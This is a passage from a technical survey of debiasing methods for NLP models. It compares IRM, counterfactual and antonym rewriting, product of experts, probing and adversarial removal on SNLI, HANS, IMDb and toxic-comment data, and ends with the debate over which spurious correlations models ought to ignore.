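| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on in-distribution data. However, the conditions favoured IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues knew the cue, made its strength differ between environments, and chose $\lambda$ by comparing out-of-distribution accuracy. They also trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. If all the weights were trained, the network might fit the training data so closely that the penalty would have little effect.

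They also tested a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the biographies so that the person's gender was typical of the profession in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other, and added errors to a quarter of the training labels. When the correlation was reversed in the test data, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with standard training and 78.8% with IRM. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

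### Actor names in film reviews

Names are harder to neutralise than arbitrary inserted words because a pretrained model may already have associations with them. Grunenwald and colleagues used a procedure from Eshuijs and colleagues to insert Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive IMDb reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. A name appeared in 5% of the reviews. The name always matched the sentiment in one environment and did so 85% of the time in the other.

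| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM, $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name matches the sentiment | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4 | 67.1 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.5 points with standard training and by only 4.5 points with IRM, but IRM was also less accurate on the original reviews. A weaker penalty, $\lambda = 10$, slightly improved accuracy over all the test reviews, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but misleading names still lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 points.

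The averages hide a difference between the two names. At $\lambda = 100$, putting Morgan Freeman into negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. Putting Adam Sandler into positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points, so the model now treated his name as slightly positive. At $\lambda = 75$, Sandler's name had almost no effect, but Freeman's still lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Grunenwald and colleagues suspect that DistilBERT's pretrained representations associate the two names with sentiment to different degrees. None of the penalties they tried neutralised both names.

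### Swapping words for their opposites

Researchers can add examples in which the cue appears with a different label, instead of reweighting existing ones. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to write the new examples. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta generated them with a dictionary of antonyms.

One Kindle book review reads, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Many negative reviews mention that the book was free, so a linear classifier gives "free" a weight of −1.41. The program replaces "boring" with "interesting", leaves "free" alone and changes the label to positive. Adding such examples moved the weight of "free" to −0.92, which is still clearly negative, partly because the program can't flip a review that contains none of the opinion words it recognizes.

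The program finds opinion words by matching similar contexts, much as in Wang and Culotta's other study, but accepts only matches with opposite labels. Of the 32 words it selected from the IMDb reviews, 27 were opinion words. The next table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews plus different kinds of rewrites.

| Rewrites added to the training data | Original test reviews | Human rewrites of them |
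|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Antonym swaps, words chosen automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Antonym swaps, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Human rewrites | 81.8 | 86.9 |

With a good word list, swapping antonyms worked almost as well on the rewritten reviews as having people rewrite more than a thousand reviews. Both versions of antonym swapping reduced accuracy on the original reviews. Wang and Culotta attribute this loss to weakening the spurious correlations, which still help on those reviews. But human rewrites weakened the same correlations without reducing accuracy, so faulty swaps are probably the main reason.

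*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of such faults. One negative sentence says that a film is so watered down that "it's amazing they had the guts to call it Wuthering Heights at all". The program changed "amazing" to "unimpressive" and labelled the result positive. In another sentence, a player "unfortunately" had to rent a games console but couldn't wait to buy the game. The program changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately" and labelled the result negative, although it was still positive.

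Howard and colleagues also tried a freer method, in which GPT-2 wrote a new sentence with the opposite sentiment that mentioned the same things as the original. They then trained RoBERTa on single sentences from IMDb with each kind of rewrite, and averaged its accuracy over 30 runs.

| Rewrites added | Human rewrites of IMDb | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
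| Antonym swaps | 94.0 | 77.1 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Written by GPT-2 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| Written by people | 97.3 | 81.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |

Antonym swaps made almost no difference outside film reviews. Human rewrites and GPT-2's sentences both helped on Amazon, and human rewrites also helped on Twitter, but none of the three helped on Yelp. A pretrained model like RoBERTa has less to gain than the simple classifiers in earlier studies because it already does well on rewritten reviews. When Howard and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-2's sentences, only about half had changed sentiment. The gain on Amazon may therefore come as much from varied training text as from removing cues.

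### Generating new inference pairs

Swapping a word for its antonym seldom changes an inference label predictably, so researchers use language models to write new inference examples. But a language model trained on SNLI also learns the dataset's artifacts. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a matching hypothesis, and found that adding the model's output directly to SNLI would have strengthened the spurious correlations.

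Wu and colleagues therefore built a filter around the z-statistic. It processes the generated pairs in batches, tracks which features are most strongly associated with each label among the pairs accepted so far, and rejects new pairs that have those features. The features include single words and two-word sequences, the length of the hypothesis, lexical overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT. The filter rejected about 85% of GPT-2's pairs for SNLI. To reduce rejections, they trained GPT-2 further to avoid the features that led to them.

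The best version filtered both SNLI and the new pairs, which gave 928,000 training examples. BERT's accuracy on the hard part of SNLI rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, while its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. When Wu and colleagues kept all of SNLI and filtered only the new pairs, accuracy was 81.8% on the hard part and 90.7% overall. The scores on the hard part are close to those that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reached by changing only the loss function. Combining the new data with a product of experts improved the results further.

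Román Jaimes had a newer model, GPT-5 mini, rewrite only the premise. The hypothesis stays the same, so a phrase like "nobody is" appears once with each of two labels. For example, "The boys are outside" becomes a contradiction when the new premise puts two boys on a trampoline "inside". Two language models checked every rewrite, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted.

A small network called ELECTRA, already trained on SNLI, classified both members of a pair correctly in 63.5% of cases. Further training on about 14,600 originals and their rewrites raised this to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. The drop may be partly because GPT-5 mini never wrote a neutral example, so only a sixth of the new training data was neutral. Mixing in an equal number of random SNLI examples, sampled afresh for each pass through the data, raised ordinary accuracy to 88.4%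 and left pair accuracy at 81.0%. The test pairs came from the same rewriting procedure and mostly contained the same phrases, so the result is little evidence about cues that the procedure didn't target.

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to handle many cues at once with *CoBA*. They train several different classifiers and compare which words each one relies on. They treat a word as essential to the label if most of the classifiers rely on it, and as spurious if only a few do. A language model then breaks the text into short subject-predicate-object statements, changes those with essential words so that the label changes, keeps those with spurious words, and writes a new text from the resulting statements.

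On human rewrites, BERT's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.8% for SNLI and from 52.3% to 87.2% for IMDb. The IMDb gain is hard to interpret because Kaushik and colleagues' BERT, trained only on original reviews, scored far above 52.3% on such rewrites. The voting rule may also fail to remove annotation artifacts. A strong cue such as "nobody" is likely to influence most classifiers, so CoBA would treat it as essential and change it along with the label, which preserves the correlation.

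### Why rewriting can fail or backfire

Joshi and He (2022) argued that training on human rewrites can help little, or even strengthen other shortcuts, because editors make too few kinds of changes. A model trained on rewrites learns to use the text that changed to predict the label and to ignore the text that didn't. It should ignore "horror", but the unchanged text can also contain genuine evidence.

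Suppose 100 reviews contain "fantastic", 90 of them positive. If editors always flip the sentiment by changing other words, as in "supposed to be fantastic", the rewrites add 90 negative and 10 positive reviews with the word. "Fantastic" is then equally common under both labels, and a model that classifies reviews by single words learns to ignore it. If editors leave the word in only half the time, 63% of the combined reviews that contain it are positive, down from 90%. A model trained on the combined data will rely more on the phrases that editors tend to change, but reviews of other products may express opinions differently.

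Editors have habits, as the original SNLI workers did. If they often turn a pair into a contradiction by adding "not", their rewrites make negation a stronger cue. Language models can likewise make lexical overlap a stronger cue. For entailments, Román Jaimes instructs GPT-5 mini to make the new premise explicitly confirm the details of the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is "A tall human standing", and the model added "tall" to the premise. The label is correct, but the two sentences now share another word, so many such edits would strengthen the association between overlap and entailment. Keeping the hypothesis fixed prevents new cues within the hypothesis but not cues that depend on both sentences.

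More rewrites of the same kind don't solve this. When Howard and colleagues increased the number of GPT-2 rewrites from about 4,700 to 7,500, accuracy kept rising on rewritten film reviews but levelled off on Amazon reviews.

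## How well do debiased models perform, and is the bias gone?

Studies of debiasing are hard to compare because they differ in training settings, bias models and number of runs. *UNMASK* compares several methods under one protocol, training BERT and RoBERTa three times with each method. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%, but BERT still got about two thirds of the non-entailed pairs in HANS wrong.

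### One comparison on two tasks

The first task was inference, with MultiNLI for training and HANS for testing. The second used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In this dataset, mentions of a religion, a race or a sexual orientation predict the toxic label, so a classifier may treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. The metric for this task is worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of the two labels with eight identities.

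The table includes three methods not yet described in this report. The weighted product is a product of experts that gives extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label. LEACE erases the directions in a network's internal representation that correspond to the cues. SCER regularises such directions and trains on the errors of the worst group.

| Method | BERT, HANS | RoBERTa, HANS | BERT, toxic comments | RoBERTa, toxic comments |
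|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Weighted product | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| SCER | 59.6 | 75.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2 | 72.5 | – | – |
| LEACE | 57.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | – | – | 71.8 | 72.1 |

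With the product of experts, the standard deviation across runs on HANS was 4 points for BERT and 1 point for RoBERTa. The next table breaks the result down by the rule each non-entailed pair violates.

| Rule that fails | BERT, standard | BERT, product | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5 | 54.3 | 80.5 | 88.4 |
| Subsequence | 1.4 | 15.3 | 30.2 | 36.4 |
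| Constituent | 5.3 | 29.0 | 40.7 | 52.0 |

Most of BERT's gain came from the lexical overlap pairs, where its three runs scored 37%, 51% and 75%. On subsequence pairs, such as "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted", BERT still answered "entailment" about 85% of the time. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the product of experts' improvement came from the subsequence and constituent rules, though their scores for each rule also include entailed pairs. The same method can therefore improve scores on different rules in different experiments.

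Half of the HANS pairs are entailed, so these scores imply that BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs fell from about 99% to 95% with the product and to 85% with Just Train Twice. (*UNMASK* gives more than 97% for every method except LEACE, which doesn't match its other figures.)

On toxic comments, retraining the last layer worked best for both models. On HANS it was no better than standard training, and it lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by 3.4 points. Scoring alone doesn't explain this difference, because retraining the last layer also did badly on MultiNLI's own worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word. It lowered BERT's accuracy on that group from 62% to 38%, while product of experts raised it to 71%. The group has only 87 test examples, so the gain from product of experts is eight more correct answers.

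*UNMASK* attributes the reversal to what the frozen layers contain. BERT may already separate toxic from harmless comments well, so a new last layer only has to give less weight to identity terms. The inference cues involve three labels and comparisons between two sentences, which may be too complex for a last layer to correct. No experiment tested this explanation directly.

A better worst-group score can also come with more errors in other groups. BERT's average score over the 16 groups of comments, weighted equally, was 77.7% with standard training and 77.6% with the product. The product raised the worst group's score by 7 points, so it must have lowered the scores of other groups.

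### What debiasing costs on ordinary data

Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (*Guide the Learner*, 2023) reran the published code of several methods six times each and found "significant discrepancies" from the original papers' results. The table gives average accuracy for BERT. Balanced FEVER is the fact-checking test in which the cues in the claims don't predict the label.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | Balanced FEVER |
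|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Debiased focal loss, both models trained together | 83.9 | 66.1 | 80.5 | 65.1 |
| Product, both models trained together | 84.1 | 63.6 | 84.4 | 64.3 |
| Product with TinyBERT | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
| Product with TinyBERT, plus standard loss | 83.3 | 66.6 | 85.3 | 62.6 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported a gain of 4.4 points on HANS from training both models together as a product of experts. Here the gain is 0.8 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. The gains on fact-checking held up better. The methods that gained the most on HANS also lost the most in-distribution accuracy on MultiNLI.

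Utama and colleagues see such losses as a sign that debiasing may simply bias a model in another direction. They argue that a model that had learned better evidence should still handle the examples it used to get right. This is too strict for examples whose label is unclear without the cue, because a model that ignores the cue will lose some correct guesses on them. But it shouldn't lose examples whose label is clear from the rest of the text. A product of experts can lose those too, because it learns little from any example that the bias model already gets right.

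Modarressi and colleagues tried to recover those examples. Their idea is that a correct prediction by the bias model doesn't make an example useless if the main model reaches the same answer from different words. They estimate how much each word contributes to each model's prediction, and compute the cosine similarity $\rho$ between the two lists of contributions. The loss mixes the product loss with the standard one:

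$$L = \rho^{*} L_{\text{product}} + \alpha\,(1-\rho^{*})\,L_{\text{standard}}, \qquad \rho^{*} = \rho^{\,\hat{p}_y^{\,\beta}}$$

Here $\hat{p}_y$ is the combined probability of the correct label, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings to tune. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the models rely on quite different words ($\rho = 0.3$). If the combined probability is 0.95, $\rho^{*}$ is 0.32 and the standard loss has more weight. If it is 0.05, $\rho^{*}$ is 0.94 and the product loss dominates.

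This version scored 82.8% on MultiNLI and 68.1% on HANS. It matched the HANS score of the product with TinyBERT while losing about half as much accuracy on MultiNLI. It scored 85.5% on FEVER, slightly above standard training, and 67.0% on the balanced version. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, confidence regularisation, which softens the training labels, also raised ordinary FEVER accuracy, from 85.8% to 86.4%, while the product lowered it to 83.3%. The product did slightly better than confidence regularisation on one balanced version of FEVER and slightly worse on another.

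### Tuning on the test set

A fair test of robustness uses a shift that the researchers couldn't prepare for. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't meet this condition, because they chose the strength of their entropy penalty on the test sets. Utama and colleagues had no development data for such tests either, so they used the default strengths from the earlier work. On FEVER, the learned-mixin with this penalty then lost 2.7 points of ordinary accuracy and gained only 2.5 and 0.5 points on the two balanced versions of the dataset.

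*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) shows how much damage tuning on the test set can do. It examines VQA-CP, the dataset of questions about images on which the learned-mixin had its largest success. The training and test answers are roughly inverted, so if "yes" is the usual answer to some type of question in training, "no" is the usual answer in the test. A method can therefore score well by avoiding whatever answers were common in training, and tuning on the test set tends to select settings that do this.

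To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built methods with no practical value. One guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. Another takes an ordinary model and excludes its top answer. Simple methods like these, including random guessing, beat the best published results on some types of question.

They also found that researchers usually measured ordinary accuracy after retraining the model on a different dataset with more balanced answers. The reported drop in ordinary accuracy was therefore for a different model from the one with the good test score.

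HANS is harder to exploit in this way. A model that reverses the overlap rule and always answers "not entailed" scores 50%, no better than one that follows the rule. But reversing the rule raises the score if a study reports only the non-entailed half, and also on PAWS, where most question pairs share their words but differ in meaning.

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) recommends choosing settings on in-distribution data, since real users don't know in advance how the distribution will shift. For ordinary models, this may reduce performance only slightly. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on MultiNLI and selected the final model using either MultiNLI's development data or that of each new test. Using the new test's data improved results by at most 2.5 points across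 six other datasets. Debiasing settings, such as the strength of the entropy penalty, can affect results much more, and choosing them on in-distribution data would tend to favour the setting that debiases least.

### Gains that stop at the targeted cue

Liu and colleagues also tested whether removing one cue helps with others. They trained BERT in a product with three bias models, based respectively on word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. In the table, "all three" multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of all three bias models. "Three main models" combines the predictions of three models, each debiased for one cue by reweighting.

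| Test | Standard | Overlap | Hypothesis | Length | All three | Three main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| SNLI, hard part | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| MultiNLI pairs with misleading hypothesis cues | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| Pairs with mismatched lengths | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

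The overlap bias model helped on HANS but lowered accuracy on every other test in the table. The hypothesis-only bias model didn't help even on the two tests for hypothesis cues, though reweighting with it gave gains of less than a point. Using all three bias models in one product was worse than standard training on every test.

One possible reason is that the overlap and length models partly rely on the same evidence. Multiplying their probabilities would then count that evidence twice and make the combination overconfident, which leads the main model to reverse the cue. But Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined two bias models successfully, so the problem isn't inevitable.

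Combining separately debiased models worked best, but it requires running three models at test time. Part of its advantage may come from averaging, which often improves accuracy without any debiasing. Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with a combination of three standard BERTs.

In the *UNMASK* experiments, the product that gained 11 points on HANS left BERT's accuracy on SNLI unchanged at about 80%. Debiasing on inference did not reliably help the models classify sentiment or news topics without further training. With the product, BERT's accuracy rose by 0.8 points on sentiment and fell by 5.8 on news topics, but both changes were within the variation between runs.

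### Would a better pretrained model do as well?

RoBERTa with standard training scored 74.5% on HANS, well above the best debiased BERT. Better pretraining also helps on many tests at once. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large raised accuracy from 63.8% to 80.0% on HANS, from 72.2% to 80.0% on the hard part of SNLI, and from 83.5% to 89.9% on MultiNLI. None of their debiasing methods came close to these results on all three.

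But debiasing can still help a model with stronger pretraining. The product of experts added 3.5 points to RoBERTa's score on HANS, where standard RoBERTa was wrong on 70% of the subsequence pairs. The toxicity results are a clearer exception to the benefit of stronger pretraining, because standard RoBERTa did worse than BERT on the worst-performing group. Pretraining may teach a model more about sentence structure without weakening the association between identity terms and toxicity.

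### Looking for the cue inside the model

A debiased model could make better predictions because it no longer represents the cue, or because it still represents the cue but uses it differently. To investigate this, researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of each text from the model's internal representation. If the probe succeeds, the property is extractable from that representation.

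Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained linear probes to detect three cues: a hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise, one that is a subsequence of the premise, and one with a negative word. Half of each probe's examples had its cue, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how easily a probe finds a property, so they also measured compression:

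$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $K$ is the number of possible answers, which is two. The numerator is the number of bits needed to write down all the answers without the probe. $L$ is the number needed with the probe, which trains on a growing part of the data and predicts the next part. If the probe learns the property from few examples, $L$ is small. For 1,000 examples, a compression of 4 means that the answers take 250 bits instead of 1,000.

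The next table shows results for BERT on MultiNLI. The HANS columns give accuracy on the non-entailed pairs that violate the rule in question.

| Model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
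| Product, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |

Standard training on MultiNLI makes the cues much easier to extract from a model's representations, and debiasing makes them easier still. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the focal loss, steadily increased compression, the measure of how easily a probe can extract the cues. Probes for nine other properties, such as verb tense and sentence length, showed little change, so the increase wasn't part of a general improvement in the representations.

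Debiasing often makes cues easier to extract, but not always. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of the focal loss improved accuracy on HANS while making overlap slightly harder to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov report that more robust models tend to have more extractable cues, with positive correlations in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue. But each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that debiasing raises extractability is therefore stronger than the evidence that extractability rises in proportion to robustness.

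### Trying to remove the cue from the representation

Another approach trains the representation to hide the cue. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, applied it to InferSent, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. They added a second classifier, the adversary, which predicts the label from the encoded hypothesis alone. The adversary adjusts its weights to lower its loss, but the gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to raise the adversary's loss while lowering the main classifier's loss.

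The adversary failed to predict the label from the hypothesis, and InferSent's accuracy on SNLI dropped only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But a new hypothesis-only classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output did almost as well as one trained on the output of an encoder that had no adversary. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular classifier, but its output still contained the information needed to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

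Their other method paired some hypotheses with random premises and reversed the gradient to the hypothesis encoder for those pairs. With strong settings, a new classifier could recover less of the bias, but the model's accuracy fell to 78.3% on SNLI and from 68.0% to 55.6% on its hard subset, where ignoring hypothesis cues should have helped. The effects also varied erratically between settings. One version predicted contradiction 53% less often when the hypothesis contained "sleeping", and another 81% more often.

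*Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) extends the first method to several adversaries at once. It also uses a stricter check, which freezes the encoder, trains 20 new classifiers and reports the highest accuracy any of them reaches.

### Does an extractable cue affect the predictions?

A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Belinkov and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on the output of an encoder with random weights, and it reached 63.3% on SNLI, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The encoder was untrained, but its output contained enough information about the words for the classifier to learn the cues itself.

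A more robust model might represent a cue more clearly because it may need to detect overlap to recognize when overlap is misleading. A model that has learned to treat overlap as evidence against entailment also needs to detect it, but that model still depends on the cue. A probe can't distinguish these two kinds of model. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves say that greater extractability is not necessarily a bad trait.

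Removing the information completely may not be desirable either. Clark and colleagues point out that their cues, unlike gender or ethnicity in work on fairness, are related to features essential to the task. It would be hard for a model to compare two sentences without representing which words they share. LEACE, which removes the directions a linear probe could use to detect the cues, lowered BERT's MultiNLI score by about 15 points.

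Testing whether a model uses a cue requires changing the cue and observing the prediction. *UNMASK* does this with the edited pairs from its search for cues, where the edit removes a cue but should keep the correct label. The product of experts reduced the average effect of these edits on BERT's probabilities by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs, so a substantial part of the effect usually remained. Retraining the last layer reduced the effect by 62% but did not improve performance on HANS. The edits would also have less effect on a model that had become less confident in general, so this measure needs to be read together with accuracy on pairs where the cue misleads.

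## Which correlations should a model be made to ignore?

Anyone who uses a debiasing method has to decide which correlations to remove, and researchers disagree about how to decide. For example, "no" in a hypothesis predicts contradiction, while in a film review "horror" predicts a negative verdict and "excellent" predicts a positive one. Hardly anyone would mind if a sentiment classifier ignored "horror", but researchers disagree more about "no" and "excellent".

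### The case for making every word uninformative

Gardner and colleagues would treat all three words alike, because context can reverse what a word suggests, as with "amazing". They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label, so if there are two labels, each word occurs equally often with both. They accept that the correlation between "excellent" and praise is useful to anyone who just wants an accurate classifier of film reviews, but it interferes with testing whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

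Real datasets fall short of this standard, and larger ones do so more visibly. In their model of data collection, the dataset builder discards a share $r$ of the examples that pair a word with the unexpected label. With two labels, the expected z-statistic of a word that occurs $n$ times is

$$z = \sqrt{n}\;\frac{r}{2-r}$$

At a threshold of $z = 5$, detecting a strong bias of $r = 0.5$ requires 225 occurrences. A bias of $r = 0.1$ requires about 9,000, and $r = 0.01$ requires about 990,000. Consistent with this, a random 24% sample of SNLI contained far fewer detectable artifacts than the whole dataset.

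A detectable correlation isn't necessarily harmful. With $r = 0.01$, the expected label accounts for only 50.25% of cases, so a model gains almost nothing by relying on the correlation. Researchers therefore can't use the test to decide which cues to remove first.

Hiring more annotators helps only if their habits differ. One writer's fondness for "sleeping" and another's for "cat" may cancel out, but a habit most annotators share, such as using "no" to write contradictions, remains.

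Gardner and colleagues recommend that people who rewrite examples make edits that change the label about half the time, whichever words they touch. They checked this on two sets of edited examples. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, edits to a typical word changed the label a little less than half the time, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, and words in the edited reviews were as strongly correlated with the label as before. However, this comparison covers only the edited reviews. If researchers train on originals and rewrites together, and every edit flips the label, the words left in place appear equally often with both labels, as happened with "horror".

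Among training methods, "Competency Problems" treats ensembles of a weak and a strong model as closest to its position, because the weak model learns the simple features and nobody has to list them. Such a method can also teach the strong model not to rely on opinion words, but under the competency view that is the right outcome.

### The case against full balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words removes too few correlations, while balancing everything removes too many. They illustrate the first problem with four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then label "not very good" positive because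 it contains "very good".

Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn from this dataset, because the pairs are the only evidence of the label. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful middle point exists. Their example shows that balancing single words isn't enough to prevent shortcuts, but not that it does harm.

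They argue that it can do harm by removing default assumptions, which readers need because texts leave a great deal unsaid. For example, when asked who the US president is, people name the current one unless the context points to another year or to a television series. The word "excellent" can support a similar default. If 80% of the reviews that contain it are positive, and the rest of a review doesn't settle whether it is positive, the best guess is an 80% chance that it is. A model that has learned to treat the word as uninformative would predict a 50% chance.

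This argument leaves open whether a model should ignore the word "horror". If horror films really do get lower scores, a guess based on genre is also a default, though it fails with a different audience. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an explicit exception only for social stereotypes, which they think models should be discouraged from using even as a fallback.

For the word "no", they would add training examples with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that a model learns how these change a sentence's meaning. They would also let models abstain. For example, they gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The model labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, although it is unclear whether the surprise was pleasant. Three methods for finding influential words each ranked "great" or "surprise" in the top three.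 One sentence can't show how common this is, but little discourages a model from using such words when it has to choose a label.

They accept that partial balancing can help. Their objection applies most to filters such as AFLite, which delete examples whose labels a model can easily predict. A filter that uses a stronger model removes more genuine evidence along with the artifacts.

### Words that predict and words that matter

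Eisenstein objects to the competency view because a word can predict the label without affecting it. "Horror" only predicts the label, while "excellent" also affects it. He would have models ignore correlations like the one for "horror", because how often people say something varies more between sources than what their words mean. Another group of reviewers may love horror films, but they will still use "excellent" as praise.

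His imaginary reviews also show how balancing one word can unbalance another. Positive reviews contain either "was great" or "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones contain either "was disappointing" or "wasn't great". The last two columns give the share of positive and of negative reviews that contain the word.

| Positive reviews | Negative reviews | "Wasn't" | "Great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "was great" | 90% "was disappointing" | 10% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
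| 90% "was great" | 90% "wasn't great" | 10% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| 50% "was great" | 50% "was disappointing" | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

In the first row, reviewers mostly write without negation, so "great" predicts the label even though nobody introduced a bias. Making "great" uninformative, as in the second row, makes "wasn't" a strong cue. Both words are uninformative only if reviewers use negation exactly half the time.

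The example also raises a problem for anyone who wants to remove "no" but keep "excellent". Negation and opinion words play the same role in these reviews, since both can predict the label and affect it. He concludes that singling out negation needs further justification.

For inference, the origin of the data may help decide which correlations a model should ignore. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, negation predicts contradiction in crowdsourced datasets but not in text produced under more natural conditions. If so, the correlation in SNLI and MultiNLI comes mainly from the crowdworkers' habits, and a model can stop relying on it and still interpret "no" correctly. This also narrows the disagreement between the competency view and its critics about this word, since both sides agree that a model should interpret "no" together with the premise.

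In Eisenstein's view, choosing a method starts with knowledge of the task. Researchers first have to decide, for example, that a film's genre or cast shouldn't affect the predicted sentiment. They can then swap genre words or actors' names in the training data, or penalise a model whose predictions change with those words. This decision is fairly easy for sentiment. When Wang and Culotta had two people sort words from reviews and online comments into spurious and genuine, the two agreed on 96%.

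### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues describe the difference between "horror" and "no" with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with word $w$ and label $y$ would lose that label if another word replaced $w$. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added $w$:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{\text{without } w} \neq y \mid w \text{ present},\, Y = y)$$

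$$\mathrm{PS} = P(Y_{\text{with } w} = y \mid w \text{ absent},\, Y \neq y)$$

The word "horror" is seldom necessary or sufficient for a label, so it is irrelevant. "No" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient. To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace features in 20 examples, then relabelled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for punctuation. These figures are rough because the sample was so small, but punctuation scored far below the other two.

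It is harder to say whether a model should ignore the correlation between "excellent" and positive labels, because that depends on the length of the text. In the three-word review "an excellent film", the word decides the label. In a long review, it's usually neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, since other sentences express the verdict too. This is consistent with *UNMASK*, which did not confirm that BERT depended on any particular list of opinion words.

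The distinction matters most for methods that erase a cue from a model's internal representation, because a model can't account for what "not" does to a sentence if its representation no longer shows that the word is there. Joshi and colleagues used a method that repeatedly removes whatever a linear classifier can use to detect the cue. They applied it to RoBERTa-large for lexical overlap, negation, and a planted cue ("!!" at the end of the hypothesis, which usually marked neutral pairs). Erasing "!!" reduced accuracy only slightly. Once overlap was mostly erased, accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments. For negation, accuracy held up longer and then dropped suddenly.

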